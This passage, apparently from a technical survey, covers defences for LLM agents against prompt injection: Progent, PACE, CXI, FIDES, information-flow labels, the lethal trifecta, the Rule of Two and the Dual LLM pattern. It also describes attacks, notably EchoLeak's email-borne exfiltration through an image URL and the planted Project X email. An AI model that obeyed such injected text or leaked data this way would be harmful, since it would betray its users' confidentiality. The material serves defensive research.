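| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

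The task completion figures come from runs with the standard attack. Under the adaptive attack, mean completion with Progent was 25.8%.

On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the request sound harmless also made it less forceful, so the agent followed it less often. If so, the result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The earlier experiments in which adaptive attacks broke most defences inside the model used much stronger methods.

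The averages include Workspace, where the small model ignored every injection even without Progent, so only Banking and Slack test the defence. Across those two, the standard attack's mean success rate fell from about 39% to 6% with Progent. In Banking, the adaptive attack succeeded more often than the standard one. With nine injected goals, the percentages correspond to eight successes in 216 attempts instead of four, which is too small a difference to show that the disguise works.

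Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the agent completed far fewer tasks in Slack and Workspace. Shi and colleagues had found little or no drop in task completion when GPT-4o wrote the policies. A weaker policy writer may explain part of the difference, but the two tests also used different agents.

This is one test of one weak model with one attack template, and it has not been peer reviewed. LaunchSafe also sells security tools based on this kind of enforcement. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try a computer-optimised attack, or one that reached its goal using only calls the policy already allowed. Their findings are consistent with two other results. Progent's developers reportedly measured attack success of about 0.5% to 4.2% when they attacked their own policy writer, and Progent also withstood the rewritten attacks by Ma and colleagues.

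### Tasks that change as the agent works

AgentDojo favours policies written in advance, because an agent can plan most of its tasks from the request alone. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a result. It introduces a benchmark, also called AgentDyn, of 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which require the agent to change its plan in this way.

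Each AgentDyn task also contains a helpful instruction from an outside source. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and the login may require a code sent by email. A defence that ignores every instruction outside the user's request will fail these tasks. The tasks average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent chooses among 33 tools instead of 20.

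| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

With GPT-4o and no attack, Progent reduced the number of completed tasks from 32 to 4. *AgentDyn* attributes this to the policy writer, which had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools. Its mistakes accumulated over a long task until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool. The low attack success rates are therefore less impressive than they look, because an agent with so few usable tools can do little for an attacker.

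The researchers chose these old models because developers had probably trained newer ones on the benchmark's standard attack. Later results suggest that better models do not remove the problem. DRIFT, another system in which a model sets constraints from an initial plan, completed 30% of AgentDyn's tasks with GPT-4o. In a later test with three 2026 models, it completed 13% to 30%, while the same models completed 63% to 75% without a defence.

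*AgentDyn* suggests that training may be a more practical defence than outside rules. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of attacks on it succeeded. But the benchmark used a fixed attack that the researchers call weak against recent models, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke a version of Meta SecAlign. The results are stronger evidence that model-written rules block too much than that training makes those rules unnecessary.

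### Checking where a value came from

A Progent rule checks an argument's value but not its source. If the policy allows email to anyone at the company, Progent treats a colleague's address the same whether it came from the user's request or an attacker placed it in an email. Two 2026 proposals check both the value and its source.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines two checks. For the planted email's `send_email` call, the checks would work roughly as follows.

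1. PACE stores a fixed copy of the call, so that nobody can change its arguments after the check.
2. It compares each argument with the values it has recorded so far. The attacker's address matches text that `read_emails` returned, so PACE marks it as coming from an untrusted source.
3. The path check looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect, and proposes blocking the call if it finds one.
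4. The effect check works out what the call would do and compares this with the permissions in the user's request. The request covers an email to the manager only, so the check fails and PACE refuses the call.

PACE derives these permissions from the user's request by fixed rules. No model takes part in its decisions, so nobody can widen the policy by putting persuasive text in an email. People still have to describe what each tool's arguments mean and what effects they have. The researchers prepared these descriptions and policies separately for each benchmark.

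The tests used three recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On AgentDojo, the most successful type of attack against that model worked every time without a defence and 8.1% of the time with PACE. Task completion fell from 73.8% to 72.1%. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded at most 0.06% of the time against all three models, and the models completed 61% to 74% of the tasks.

*PACE* also reports new results for Progent that are much worse than the original ones. On the PASB benchmark, the most successful type of attack worked 62.5% to 80% of the time with Progent, compared with 0% to 5% with PACE. On MCPTox, which puts malicious text in tool descriptions, the rates were 8.8% to 46.4% with Progent and at most 2.7% with PACE. Poisoned descriptions could plausibly mislead Progent's policy writer, which reads them as trusted text. But the researchers were testing a competitor's system, so the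 fairness of the comparison depends on how well they configured it.

PACE's effect check, which compares a call with the user's request, is more useful than its path check. On a sample of AgentDojo cases, either check alone stopped every attack, but the path check cut task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the effect check left it at 64.6%. The path check stops so many calls because an agent working with emails and web pages uses something it has read in almost every call. On AgentDyn, it proposed stopping 88% of the calls it examined.

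In the tested version of PACE, the effect check therefore overrides the path check. This keeps the agent useful, but the researchers' proof that untrusted data cannot reach a harmful effect applies to a stricter version that they did not test. It is also unclear how much PACE reduces task completion. The drop was less than three percentage points on the full AgentDyn benchmark, but completion halved, from 66.7% to 33.3%, on the sample used to compare the two checks.

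*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) divides authority more finely. Its system, CXI, requires separate authorisation for each important argument, for the exact effect of the call, and for making the call at all. For example, a coding agent might read an automated test log that names a faulty file. Trusted code can check the file path and release it for use only in the `file_path` argument. CXI does not allow the log to determine which tool runs, mark a change as approved or trigger a second attempt.

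For a code change, CXI authorises a specific edit to a specific version of the files, and the agent cannot reuse that authorisation elsewhere. In the Project X task, the directory could supply the recipient, the summary would count as plain data, and a single-use permission would allow one email. If another agent later reads the summary, CXI treats it as untrusted text again.

Agents under CXI safely completed 231 of 400 coding tasks. In 73 others the software could not parse the model's output, in 61 CXI did not authorise the proposed change, and in 35 the agent made an authorised change that did not solve the task. Santos-Grueiro did not observe CXI allowing any unauthorised argument, effect or call. This is good evidence that the software applied its policy correctly, but not that the policy was right, because the policy itself defined what counted as unauthorised.

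CXI also shows how much work precise rules require. Its policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 arguments and came with 141 tests. A first audit found 18 problems, including arguments with unrecognised effects and approvals expressed in ordinary language. Santos-Grueiro warns that policies written by others would need their own review.

Tracing values also becomes harder when a model rewrites them. PACE can recognise a secret in several common encodings, but it may miss one that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. The underlying problem, according to Narisetty and colleagues, is that software with access only to tool calls and their results cannot observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument.

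## Information-flow labels and what they add to access control

Access control determines who may open a file, but it doesn't limit where the contents go once a program has legitimately read them. Capabilities leave the same gap. This gap matters more for agents than for most programs, because an agent copies everything it reads into one conversation and may use any of it in any later output. *Permit* (2026), which covers language models inside companies, describes a similar disconnect between the information a model can access and how the model uses it.

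Information-flow control addresses this gap by labelling data and restricting where that data, and anything derived from it, may go. ChainCaps's budgets of permitted destinations are a simple version. Fuller versions also track whether the data came from a trustworthy source.

### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, shows what access control can miss. Security researchers at Aim Labs published it in June 2025 under the name EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could have used the flaw to steal confidential data by sending a single email.

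Copilot could read the emails and files that its user could read. The outsider's email contained instructions disguised as normal business text. When the user later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot retrieved this email together with internal documents. It followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The program displaying the answer requested the image without a click from the user, which sent the details to the outsider. Microsoft allowed such requests only to approved domains, but this one went through an approved Microsoft service. The stolen files left Claude Cowork in a similar way, through Anthropic's own address.

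Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Copilot read only what its user was entitled to read, so no access check on the files failed. The failure came afterwards, when an outsider's text and confidential text were in the same conversation, which had a route to the internet. Aim Labs' own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), calls this an "LLM Scope Violation". A rule that internal documents may go only to employees would have forbidden the image request, but to apply it, software has to know that the requested address contained material from an internal document.

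Reddy and Gujral suggest, among other remedies, wrapping outside text in special tags and instructing the model not to follow commands between them. Like Spotlighting, this relies on the prompt to restrain the model. *Permit* adjusts the model's internal representations to match each user's permissions, and reports leakage of 0.0% to 2.5%. This too changes only how likely a leak is. In information-flow control, ordinary software keeps the labels and applies the restrictions instead.

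### Labels and how they combine

A confidentiality label marks who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label marks whether it comes from a trusted source. The software stores these labels separately from the text, so an attacker can't change an email's label by what they write in the email.

The usual rules for combining labels go back to Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice is a set of labels with an order, written ⊑. Here, ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁. Data may move from a less restrictive label to a more restrictive one, but not back. For example, a public statistic may go into a secret report, but the report may not go on a public website.

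Any two labels in a lattice have a join, written ⊔. It is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. If a program derives *z* from *x* and *y*, it gives *z* the label

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*).

Costa and colleagues use two kinds of label for confidentiality and two for integrity.

| Kind of label | What it records | How two labels combine |
|---|---|---|
| Public or secret | Whether the data is confidential | Secret if either input is secret |
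| Set of readers | Who may read the data | Only readers allowed for both inputs |
| Trusted or untrusted | Whether the source is reliable | Untrusted if either input is untrusted |
| Set of writers | Who may have contributed to the data | Everyone who may have written either input |

Suppose that A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another. A summary of both may go only to B and C, because A has no right to the second document and D has no right to the first. In symbols,

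{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

If the same sets record who may have written the documents, the join is their union, {A, B, C, D}, because any of the four could have influenced the summary. The operations differ because data becomes more restricted when it loses a permitted reader, but less trustworthy when it gains a possible writer.

An agent needs both kinds of label, so each piece of data gets a pair. A page from the public web is untrusted and public, while a record from a company database might be trusted and secret. Neither pair is more restrictive than the other overall. An answer that draws on both gets their join, which is untrusted and secret.

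Labels can also record other things, such as a set of people who must all approve an action (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, 2024). Combining data with two such labels would require approval from everyone in either set.

### Where the labels come from

Many organisations already have some of the information they need to label their data. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that corporate mail servers mark messages from outside, and that Google Workspace and Microsoft SharePoint let companies classify documents by sensitivity. A developer can also specify, once for each tool, how to label its output. Software can give any unlabelled document the most restrictive label, which is safe but may make the document useless to the agent.

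A single label for a whole tool result is often too crude. Costa and colleagues allow a separate label for each field, so an email's authenticated sender address can count as trusted while its body does not. But authentication proves only who sent the email, and a trusted sender may forward an attacker's text without noticing the instructions in it.

Developers must also choose whom to count as a permitted reader. Costa and colleagues suggest using an email's sender and recipients. This is sensible for a contract from a client, but it lets any outsider restrict what the agent may do by sending an email. Suppose the user and the manager may read the honest Project X emails, while the attacker and the user may read the planted one. Joining these labels leaves the user as the only permitted reader, so the agent may not send the summary to the manager. A developer could avoid this by treating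 mail from unknown senders as public, but that would sometimes expose a message its sender meant to be private.

The guarantees described below assume the labels are correct. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injected goals used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a developer labelling a real mailbox does not know in advance where attacks will appear.

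### How a label passes through a model call

Costa and colleagues built FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) at Microsoft. Its planner keeps a label for the whole conversation as well as for individual messages. If the user and the manager can read the legitimate emails and the planted email counts as public, the simplest version of the loop would handle the Project X request as follows.

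1. The system message and the user's request normally count as trusted and public, so the conversation starts with that label.
2. The model requests `read_emails`. This call takes the conversation's label and passes any check that requires a trusted context.
3. The tool returns the emails with their labels. The loop joins these with the conversation's label, which becomes untrusted and readable only by the user and the manager.
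4. The model returns a `send_email` call. The loop gives the choice of tool and every argument the label of the whole conversation, including the tool descriptions.
5. Before running the call, the loop compares its labels with the policy. If the call goes ahead, its result takes on the labels of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

The loop also labels whatever a tool writes. If the agent saves a summary of untrusted emails in a file, the file is still labeled untrusted when the agent opens it later. An attacker therefore cannot remove the label by having the agent store the text and read it back, as long as the loop has a complete list of what each tool may read and write.

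Taint is the restrictive label that a conversation takes on from its contents. In the Project X example, even the manager's address is tainted at step 4, although it may have come from the company directory. The model produced the address after reading the planted email, and the loop cannot determine whether the email influenced the model's choice.

When an ordinary program adds two numbers, its instructions show exactly which inputs affect the result, so a programmer can write a fixed rule for the result's label. A language model has no such instructions to inspect. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that any part of its input can influence any part of its output. Searching the output for copied text would not be enough, since an injected instruction can change the model's choice without appearing in the result. The only label certain to be restrictive enough is the join of the labels on everything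 in the context.

The same rule over-restricts contexts, as ChainCaps's single budget for each conversation did. One untrusted web page can taint everything the agent does afterwards, even if the page turns out to be irrelevant. Information-flow researchers call this label creep. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, which used AgentDojo's office tasks and the now old GPT-4o, turning on the checks cut a basic agent's task completion from 75% to 37%.

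### Two policies and the Project X email

Labels do not block anything on their own. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies that use them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls these policies trusted action and permitted flow.

- Trusted action: the agent may make a consequential call only if the decision to call the tool came from a trusted context. The policy can require particular arguments to be trusted too.
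- Permitted flow: the agent may send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader. If *S* is the set of permitted readers and *R* the set of recipients, the condition is *R* ⊆ *S*.

Four calls show how the policies differ. The agent makes the first three after reading the planted email, and the labels are the same as before. Before the fourth, the agent has read only a salary record, which comes from a trusted company database and may be read by the user and the personnel department.

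| Call | Trusted action alone | Permitted flow alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an honest project summary to the manager | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Send the user's private email to the attacker | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send the manager a false summary dictated by the planted email | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Send the salary record to the user's mortgage adviser, as the user asked | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

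The trusted action policy alone stops the attack, but it also blocks the agent from sending an accurate summary once the planted email is in the context. The policy can't distinguish the accurate summary from the false one because the model wrote both after reading the same emails.

Permitted flow alone limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it. An attacker can influence what the agent sends, but cannot make it send data to anyone who lacks the right to read it. The policy also does not restrict consequential actions that send no data, such as deleting the project emails, so it is a poor choice as the only defence for an agent that can change files or make payments.

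Under trusted action alone, the agent may send the salary record to someone who is not on its list of readers. Costa and colleagues compare this to robust declassification. Declassification is a deliberate decision to let confidential data reach more readers, and it is robust if an attacker cannot bring it about. They argue that one can assume such a release is intentional if it happens in a trusted context. That assumption is reasonable when the user has named the recipient, but less convincing when the model has misunderstood the request.

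Requiring both policies gives the most protection but blocks all four calls, including the two that the user wanted. Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's developers, use a more permissive combination, in which a call that sends data may go ahead if it satisfies either policy, while other consequential calls need a trusted context. In the table, this would allow the honest summary and the salary record and block the theft of the private email, but it would also allow the false summary.

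Kolluri and colleagues consider the two policies sufficient for most practical situations. That is persuasive for theft, because an injected instruction cannot add a reader to a label. But the either-or combination protects the summary the manager relies on less well than it protects the user's mailbox. A company that makes decisions based on such summaries might reasonably want the stricter rule.

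The policies can be more selective if different arguments carry different labels. A developer could require the recipient of an email to be trusted but let the body depend on untrusted text. This makes no difference in the simplest loop, where every argument gets the same label because the model chooses them all in the same tainted context. FIDES gets separate labels by keeping untrusted text in variables that the planner cannot read.

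EchoLeak shows that where a policy is checked matters as much as the policy itself. FIDES normally checks tool calls and treats the final answer to the user as harmless, but Copilot leaked data through its answer. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can also check the policy before answers and model queries. The permitted-flow policy would have blocked the leak if it had been checked before the answer and the image's destination had been included among the answer's recipients. If the developer had assumed that only the user would receive the answer, the data would still have escaped, even with correct labels.

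### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a strict standard for confidentiality in 1982, called noninterference. A system satisfies it if changing the secret data never changes anything that an outsider can observe. Write *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ when two sets of stored data contain the same public data but perhaps different secrets. Noninterference requires that

if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then run(*d*₁) =ₗ run(*d*₂),

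where run(*d*) is the stored data after the system has finished. For an agent, this means that the contents of a secret file may not affect its public actions in any way, including its choice of which action to take.

FIDES enforces a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Take one run of the agent, starting from *d*₁, and let *g* be the function that describes what its steps did to the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

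if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂).

Under noninterference, the agent starts again with different secrets and may choose different steps, whereas explicit secrecy changes only the secrets and keeps the steps the same.

Suppose an agent attaches a secret salary file to an email to an outsider. If the file had contained different figures, the same step would have sent different data, so the agent violates both explicit secrecy and noninterference. Suppose instead that the agent reads the file and visits one public web page if the salary is above a threshold and another if it is below. Visiting the first page has the same public effect whatever the file contains, so explicit secrecy holds. But anyone who sees which page the agent visits learns something about the salary, and this implicit flow violates noninterference.

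Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy, the weaker property, because they thought noninterference would make agents nearly useless. Under noninterference, an agent that had made a tool call that might read secret data could no longer call a tool that might affect public data, even if the two calls were unrelated. An assistant that had looked at the user's calendar could not then update a public web page. They note that explicit secrecy is an established compromise, used by web browsers and by TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones.

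The proof treats the model as deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, and it leaves out signals such as the timing of actions or the length of network messages. These limits matter most when an attacker can watch the agent closely and repeat an attack many times. Explicit secrecy covers the main danger in theft through an email or an uploaded file, because the email or file carries the stolen data directly.

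### Two simpler rules without labels

Labelling every email and document requires changes to the software around the agent, which someone who merely connects existing tools cannot make. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers such users a simpler rule. An attacker can steal data if an agent combines three features:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
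- a way to communicate externally.

Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. He lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had found such attacks since April 2023, and also mentions the Copilot flaw. The companies fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Users who combine tools from different suppliers cannot count on such a fix, because no single supplier controls the whole combination.

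The trifecta uses the same distinctions as information-flow labels. Private data corresponds to a restrictive confidentiality label, and untrusted content to an untrusted integrity label. But Willison's rule applies to what the agent could read and send, whereas a label records what the agent has actually read. The Project X agent has all three features as soon as it can read and send email, because a mailbox contains both private messages and text from strangers. Willison's rule would forbid that agent, while FIDES could let it run and block only the calls that break the policy.

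Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties unless a person, or another reliable check, supervises it:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like the Project X agent. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A, or run in a test environment without real private data, which removes B, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. For Project X, limiting `send_email` to the manager would be the most practical choice. Meta acknowledges that its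 rule does not cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's response.

The Rule of Two also allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. For example, an agent could browse the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. This resembles taint tracking for the whole session, except that the developer decides in advance when the restrictions change, whereas FIDES changes them according to the labels of incoming data.

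Willison argued in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram of its rule was wrong to mark the combination of untrusted inputs and the ability to change things as safe, because an attacker can use that combination to cause harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public website could be tricked into defacing the site. The rule's developers accepted the objection and changed the diagram.

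The two FIDES policies handle this case better because they treat data theft and unwanted actions as separate problems. The trusted-action policy would block the edit to the website even if the agent had seen nothing confidential. The permitted-flow policy applies only when the agent is about to send data. Meta's rule covers both problems with a single count of properties, which is easier to remember but can miss harms that need only two of the three.

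Simple rules also depend on a complete list of the agent's routes to the outside. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a developer who looked only at its tools might have concluded that it lacked property C. But it could communicate through images in its answers. Labels would not have revealed that route either. Once a developer knows about it, though, a label-based policy can allow images when the answer contains only public data, while the simpler rules would require removing a whole property or adding supervision.

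The trifecta and the Rule of Two are most useful before anyone builds or connects an agent, since a developer can apply them with only a list of tools and data sources. They are too coarse for an assistant meant to read and answer private mail from strangers. Meta recommends supervision for such cases, but warns that a user may confirm a request without thinking.

### Dropping inputs that did not matter

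Label creep would be less of a problem if the software could ignore documents that had no effect on the output. Siddiqui and colleagues propose a way to do this, called permissive label propagation. In their example, an agent searches the web for the population of New York City and finds about 8.4 million in a trusted source and around 8 million in an untrusted one. Under the ordinary rule, the answer is labeled untrusted, even though the trusted source alone would have been enough.

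Their method works as follows.

1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
2. The software considers a less restrictive label, such as "trusted", and removes every document that does not qualify for it.
3. It calculates how probable the original answer would have been with only the remaining documents. If the answer is nearly as probable as before, the documents it removed were probably unnecessary.
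4. The model answers again, using only the remaining documents. The software returns this second answer with the less restrictive label.

The third step uses perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. It is the inverse of the average probability that the model gives each token, calculated as a geometric mean. The usefulness *U* of a set of documents is the negative of the answer's perplexity, and the software accepts the smaller set if

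*U*(all documents) − *U*(remaining documents) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. Suppose the average probability is 0.8 with all the documents and 0.7 without the untrusted one. The perplexities are 1.25 and about 1.43, a difference of 0.18. With λ = 0.2, the value in Siddiqui and colleagues' agent test, the software would accept the change.

The security guarantee comes from answering again in a model call that leaves out the removed documents, so hidden instructions in them cannot affect the second answer's wording. The guarantee does not depend on the probability calculation, which relies on a model and could be wrong or manipulated by an attacker. If the software wrongly removes a document that the answer needed, the answer may get worse, but its label will still be correct.

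Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2, a model family from 2023, so their figures are dated. In 20 agent conversations where a less restrictive label was possible, the method found one 17 times with the smaller model and 19 times with the larger. Asking the model which documents it had used worked 9 times with the smaller model and 16 with the larger. The task was harder with news articles, where the smaller model got the improved label right for 57% of the questions that allowed an improvement, and the larger one for only 39%. The best value of λ also differed between types of text, so a developer would have to tune it.

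The method needs extra model calls. With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, the software scores the answer once more and then has the model write it again. With many labels that cannot be ordered, the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of documents. If the developer already knows that an answer must be trusted, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend skipping the search and retrieving only trusted documents.

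In the Project X task, the method could help if the developer trusts authenticated emails from colleagues. If the model ignores the planted email and writes an accurate summary, that summary is almost as probable without the planted email. The model therefore writes it again from the colleagues' emails alone, and the resulting `send_email` call comes from a trusted context. If the model instead follows the planted email, its first answer requests an email to the attacker. That request would be very improbable from the colleagues' emails alone, so the label stays untrusted and the trusted-action policy blocks the call. The attacker cannot redirect the task but can still stop it, and Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could disrupt an agent this way by adding distracting text that prevents the software from improving the label.

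A trusted source can also make untrusted information usable by repeating it. In Siddiqui and colleagues' example, an untrusted web page suggests a potentially dangerous command, and a university's IT administrator later confirms it. The software can then drop the web page and rely on the administrator's message. This is a form of endorsement, which means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted. It is only as reliable as the person who repeats the information. An administrator who pastes in a whole web page may also endorse instructions hidden in it.

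Permissive propagation cannot help when the untrusted text is essential to the task. If the reason for Project X's delay appears only in an email from an outside supplier, any useful summary must use that email. FIDES could accommodate permissive propagation, but Costa and colleagues left it out for simplicity. Instead, FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the planner's context from the start, so the decision to send an email can remain trusted even when the email's contents are not.

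## Keeping untrusted content away from the model that plans

FIDES hides text from the planner, an idea it takes from an older design. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed building an assistant from two large language models (LLMs), so that the one with access to tools never reads text from strangers. If only trusted text enters that model's context, an attacker cannot give it instructions by email.

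### Willison's two models

The privileged model receives the user's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because Willison assumes it could start following an attacker's instructions at any moment. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between the two models and runs the tools. When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the three parts work as follows.

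1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and gives the result a name, `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
5. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
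6. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`. The controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the reply.

The privileged model works with the names and never receives the email or the summary. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

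Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes all the protection. An attacker can also still deceive the user. An injected instruction could make the quarantined model produce a summary that contains the user's private data in encoded form, with instructions to paste that data into a website.

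### How FIDES hides a result

Willison's controller hides all text that might contain an injection, while FIDES hides a value only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. Costa and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows.

1. A tool returns a result, with a label on the whole result or on each field.
2. FIDES compares each label with the label of the planner's context. The planner may see a value *v* if ℓ(*v*) ⊑ ℓ(context), because adding that value leaves the context's label unchanged.
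3. FIDES stores any other value in memory with its label, under a new name such as `#read_emails_0`. Only the name goes into the conversation.
4. The planner chooses its next tool call and can use the name as an argument.
5. FIDES replaces the name with the stored value and its label, checks the call against the policy and runs it.

The planner can therefore still see the trusted parts of a result. If a mail server has authenticated an email's sender, the planner may see the sender's address and the date, with placeholder names in place of the subject and body.

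Because a hidden value keeps its own label, the choice to call `send_email` and the manager's address can be trusted even though the body is not. A policy that requires only a trusted decision and a trusted recipient would allow the agent to send the Project X summary.

The planner can complete some tasks using only the visible structure of a result. In one AgentDojo test, the user asked the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The planner could not see the channel names or message texts, but it could see how many messages each channel contained. It found an empty channel and passed that channel's name, still hidden, to the tool that adds a user. However, someone who can post messages could influence which channel the planner chooses, even if the planner never reads those messages.

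The planner can also ask to read a hidden value, but this taints its context as in a basic agent.

### Forwarding three emails

Costa and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who asks the agent to send the three latest emails to someone on Slack. Their informal policy for this example allows a tool call only if the model chose it using inputs from trusted sources.

A basic agent makes two calls:

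1. `read_emails(number=3)`
2. `send_message(to=user, message=`the text of the emails`)`

The second call breaks the policy, because the planner has read the emails by the time it makes the call. With hidden variables, the calls are almost the same:

1. `read_emails(number=3)`
2. `send_message(to=user, message=#read_emails_0)`

The planner makes the second call without having read the emails, so the policy allows it. An injected instruction to send the emails to someone else has no effect, because FIDES only inserts it into the message as part of the text. The recipient still receives that text, including any malicious link. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues therefore counted a message with an untrusted link as a violation of the confidentiality policy.

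### Summarising them first

If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails. If the planner reads them itself, by calling a tool named `inspect` on `#read_emails_0` before it sends the message, the emails enter its context and the policy blocks the message. If a quarantined model reads them, the task takes three calls and the planner reads none of the emails.

1. The planner calls `read_emails` and receives only the name `#read_emails_0`.
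2. It calls `query_llm` with that name and a request for a summary. FIDES passes the request and the emails to a model without tools, and stores the answer as `#query_llm_0`.
3. It calls `send_message` with the recipient the user chose, and gives `#query_llm_0` as the text.

The answer's label is the join of the labels of the context and every variable in the query, so the summary remains untrusted. The planner's context stays trusted, and the policy allows the message.

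An attacker can still affect the summary because the message itself doesn't have to be trusted. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The false report that Project X is on schedule would get through for the same reason. A developer could prevent this by requiring the message to be trusted too, but the agent could then never send a summary of untrusted emails.

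*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical analysis of agent designs, shows that a quarantined model can also leak data. In its example, the quarantined model drafts a reply to an email and can read the user's private notes. An injection in the email makes it quote the notes in the reply. The agent then sends the reply with a tool call, so the notes leak even though the quarantined model made no tool call itself. The remedy is to give the reply the same private label as the notes and have a monitor check that label before the agent sends anything.

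FIDES keeps such labels, but a policy has to use them. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues allowed the agent to send an email if its recipients were permitted to read the contents or if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. The second condition would seem to let the leaked notes through whenever the user had asked for a reply, because the decision to send was trusted even though an attacker had influenced the wording. A company that gives a quarantined model both private and outside text should therefore check that the recipients of every message are permitted to read it.

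### Attacks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which served as both the planner and the quarantined model. They used a fixed attack and assumed the attacker knows the agent's tools. They also tested a strict version that hides untrusted values but has no quarantined model and no way to read a hidden value.

The table counts successful injections and gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. The means give the four workplaces equal weight.

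| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Strict hiding, no checks | 0 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 57.4 | 38.1 | 46.5 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

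Without policy checks, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES because the planner could read hidden values and act on them. That is no better than the 20 that succeeded when the model just chose its tools in advance and lost access to the rest. With strict hiding, no injection succeeded even without checks, because the planner could not read the attacker's text.

The checks alone also reduced the basic agent's count to zero. So in this test, the policy made FIDES secure, and the hidden variables let it complete tasks the policy would otherwise have blocked.

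Costa and colleagues say that almost all attacks succeeded against the basic agent. This seems too strong, because AgentDojo has at least 629 pairs of tasks and injected goals, and the 152 successful attacks are less than a quarter of that.

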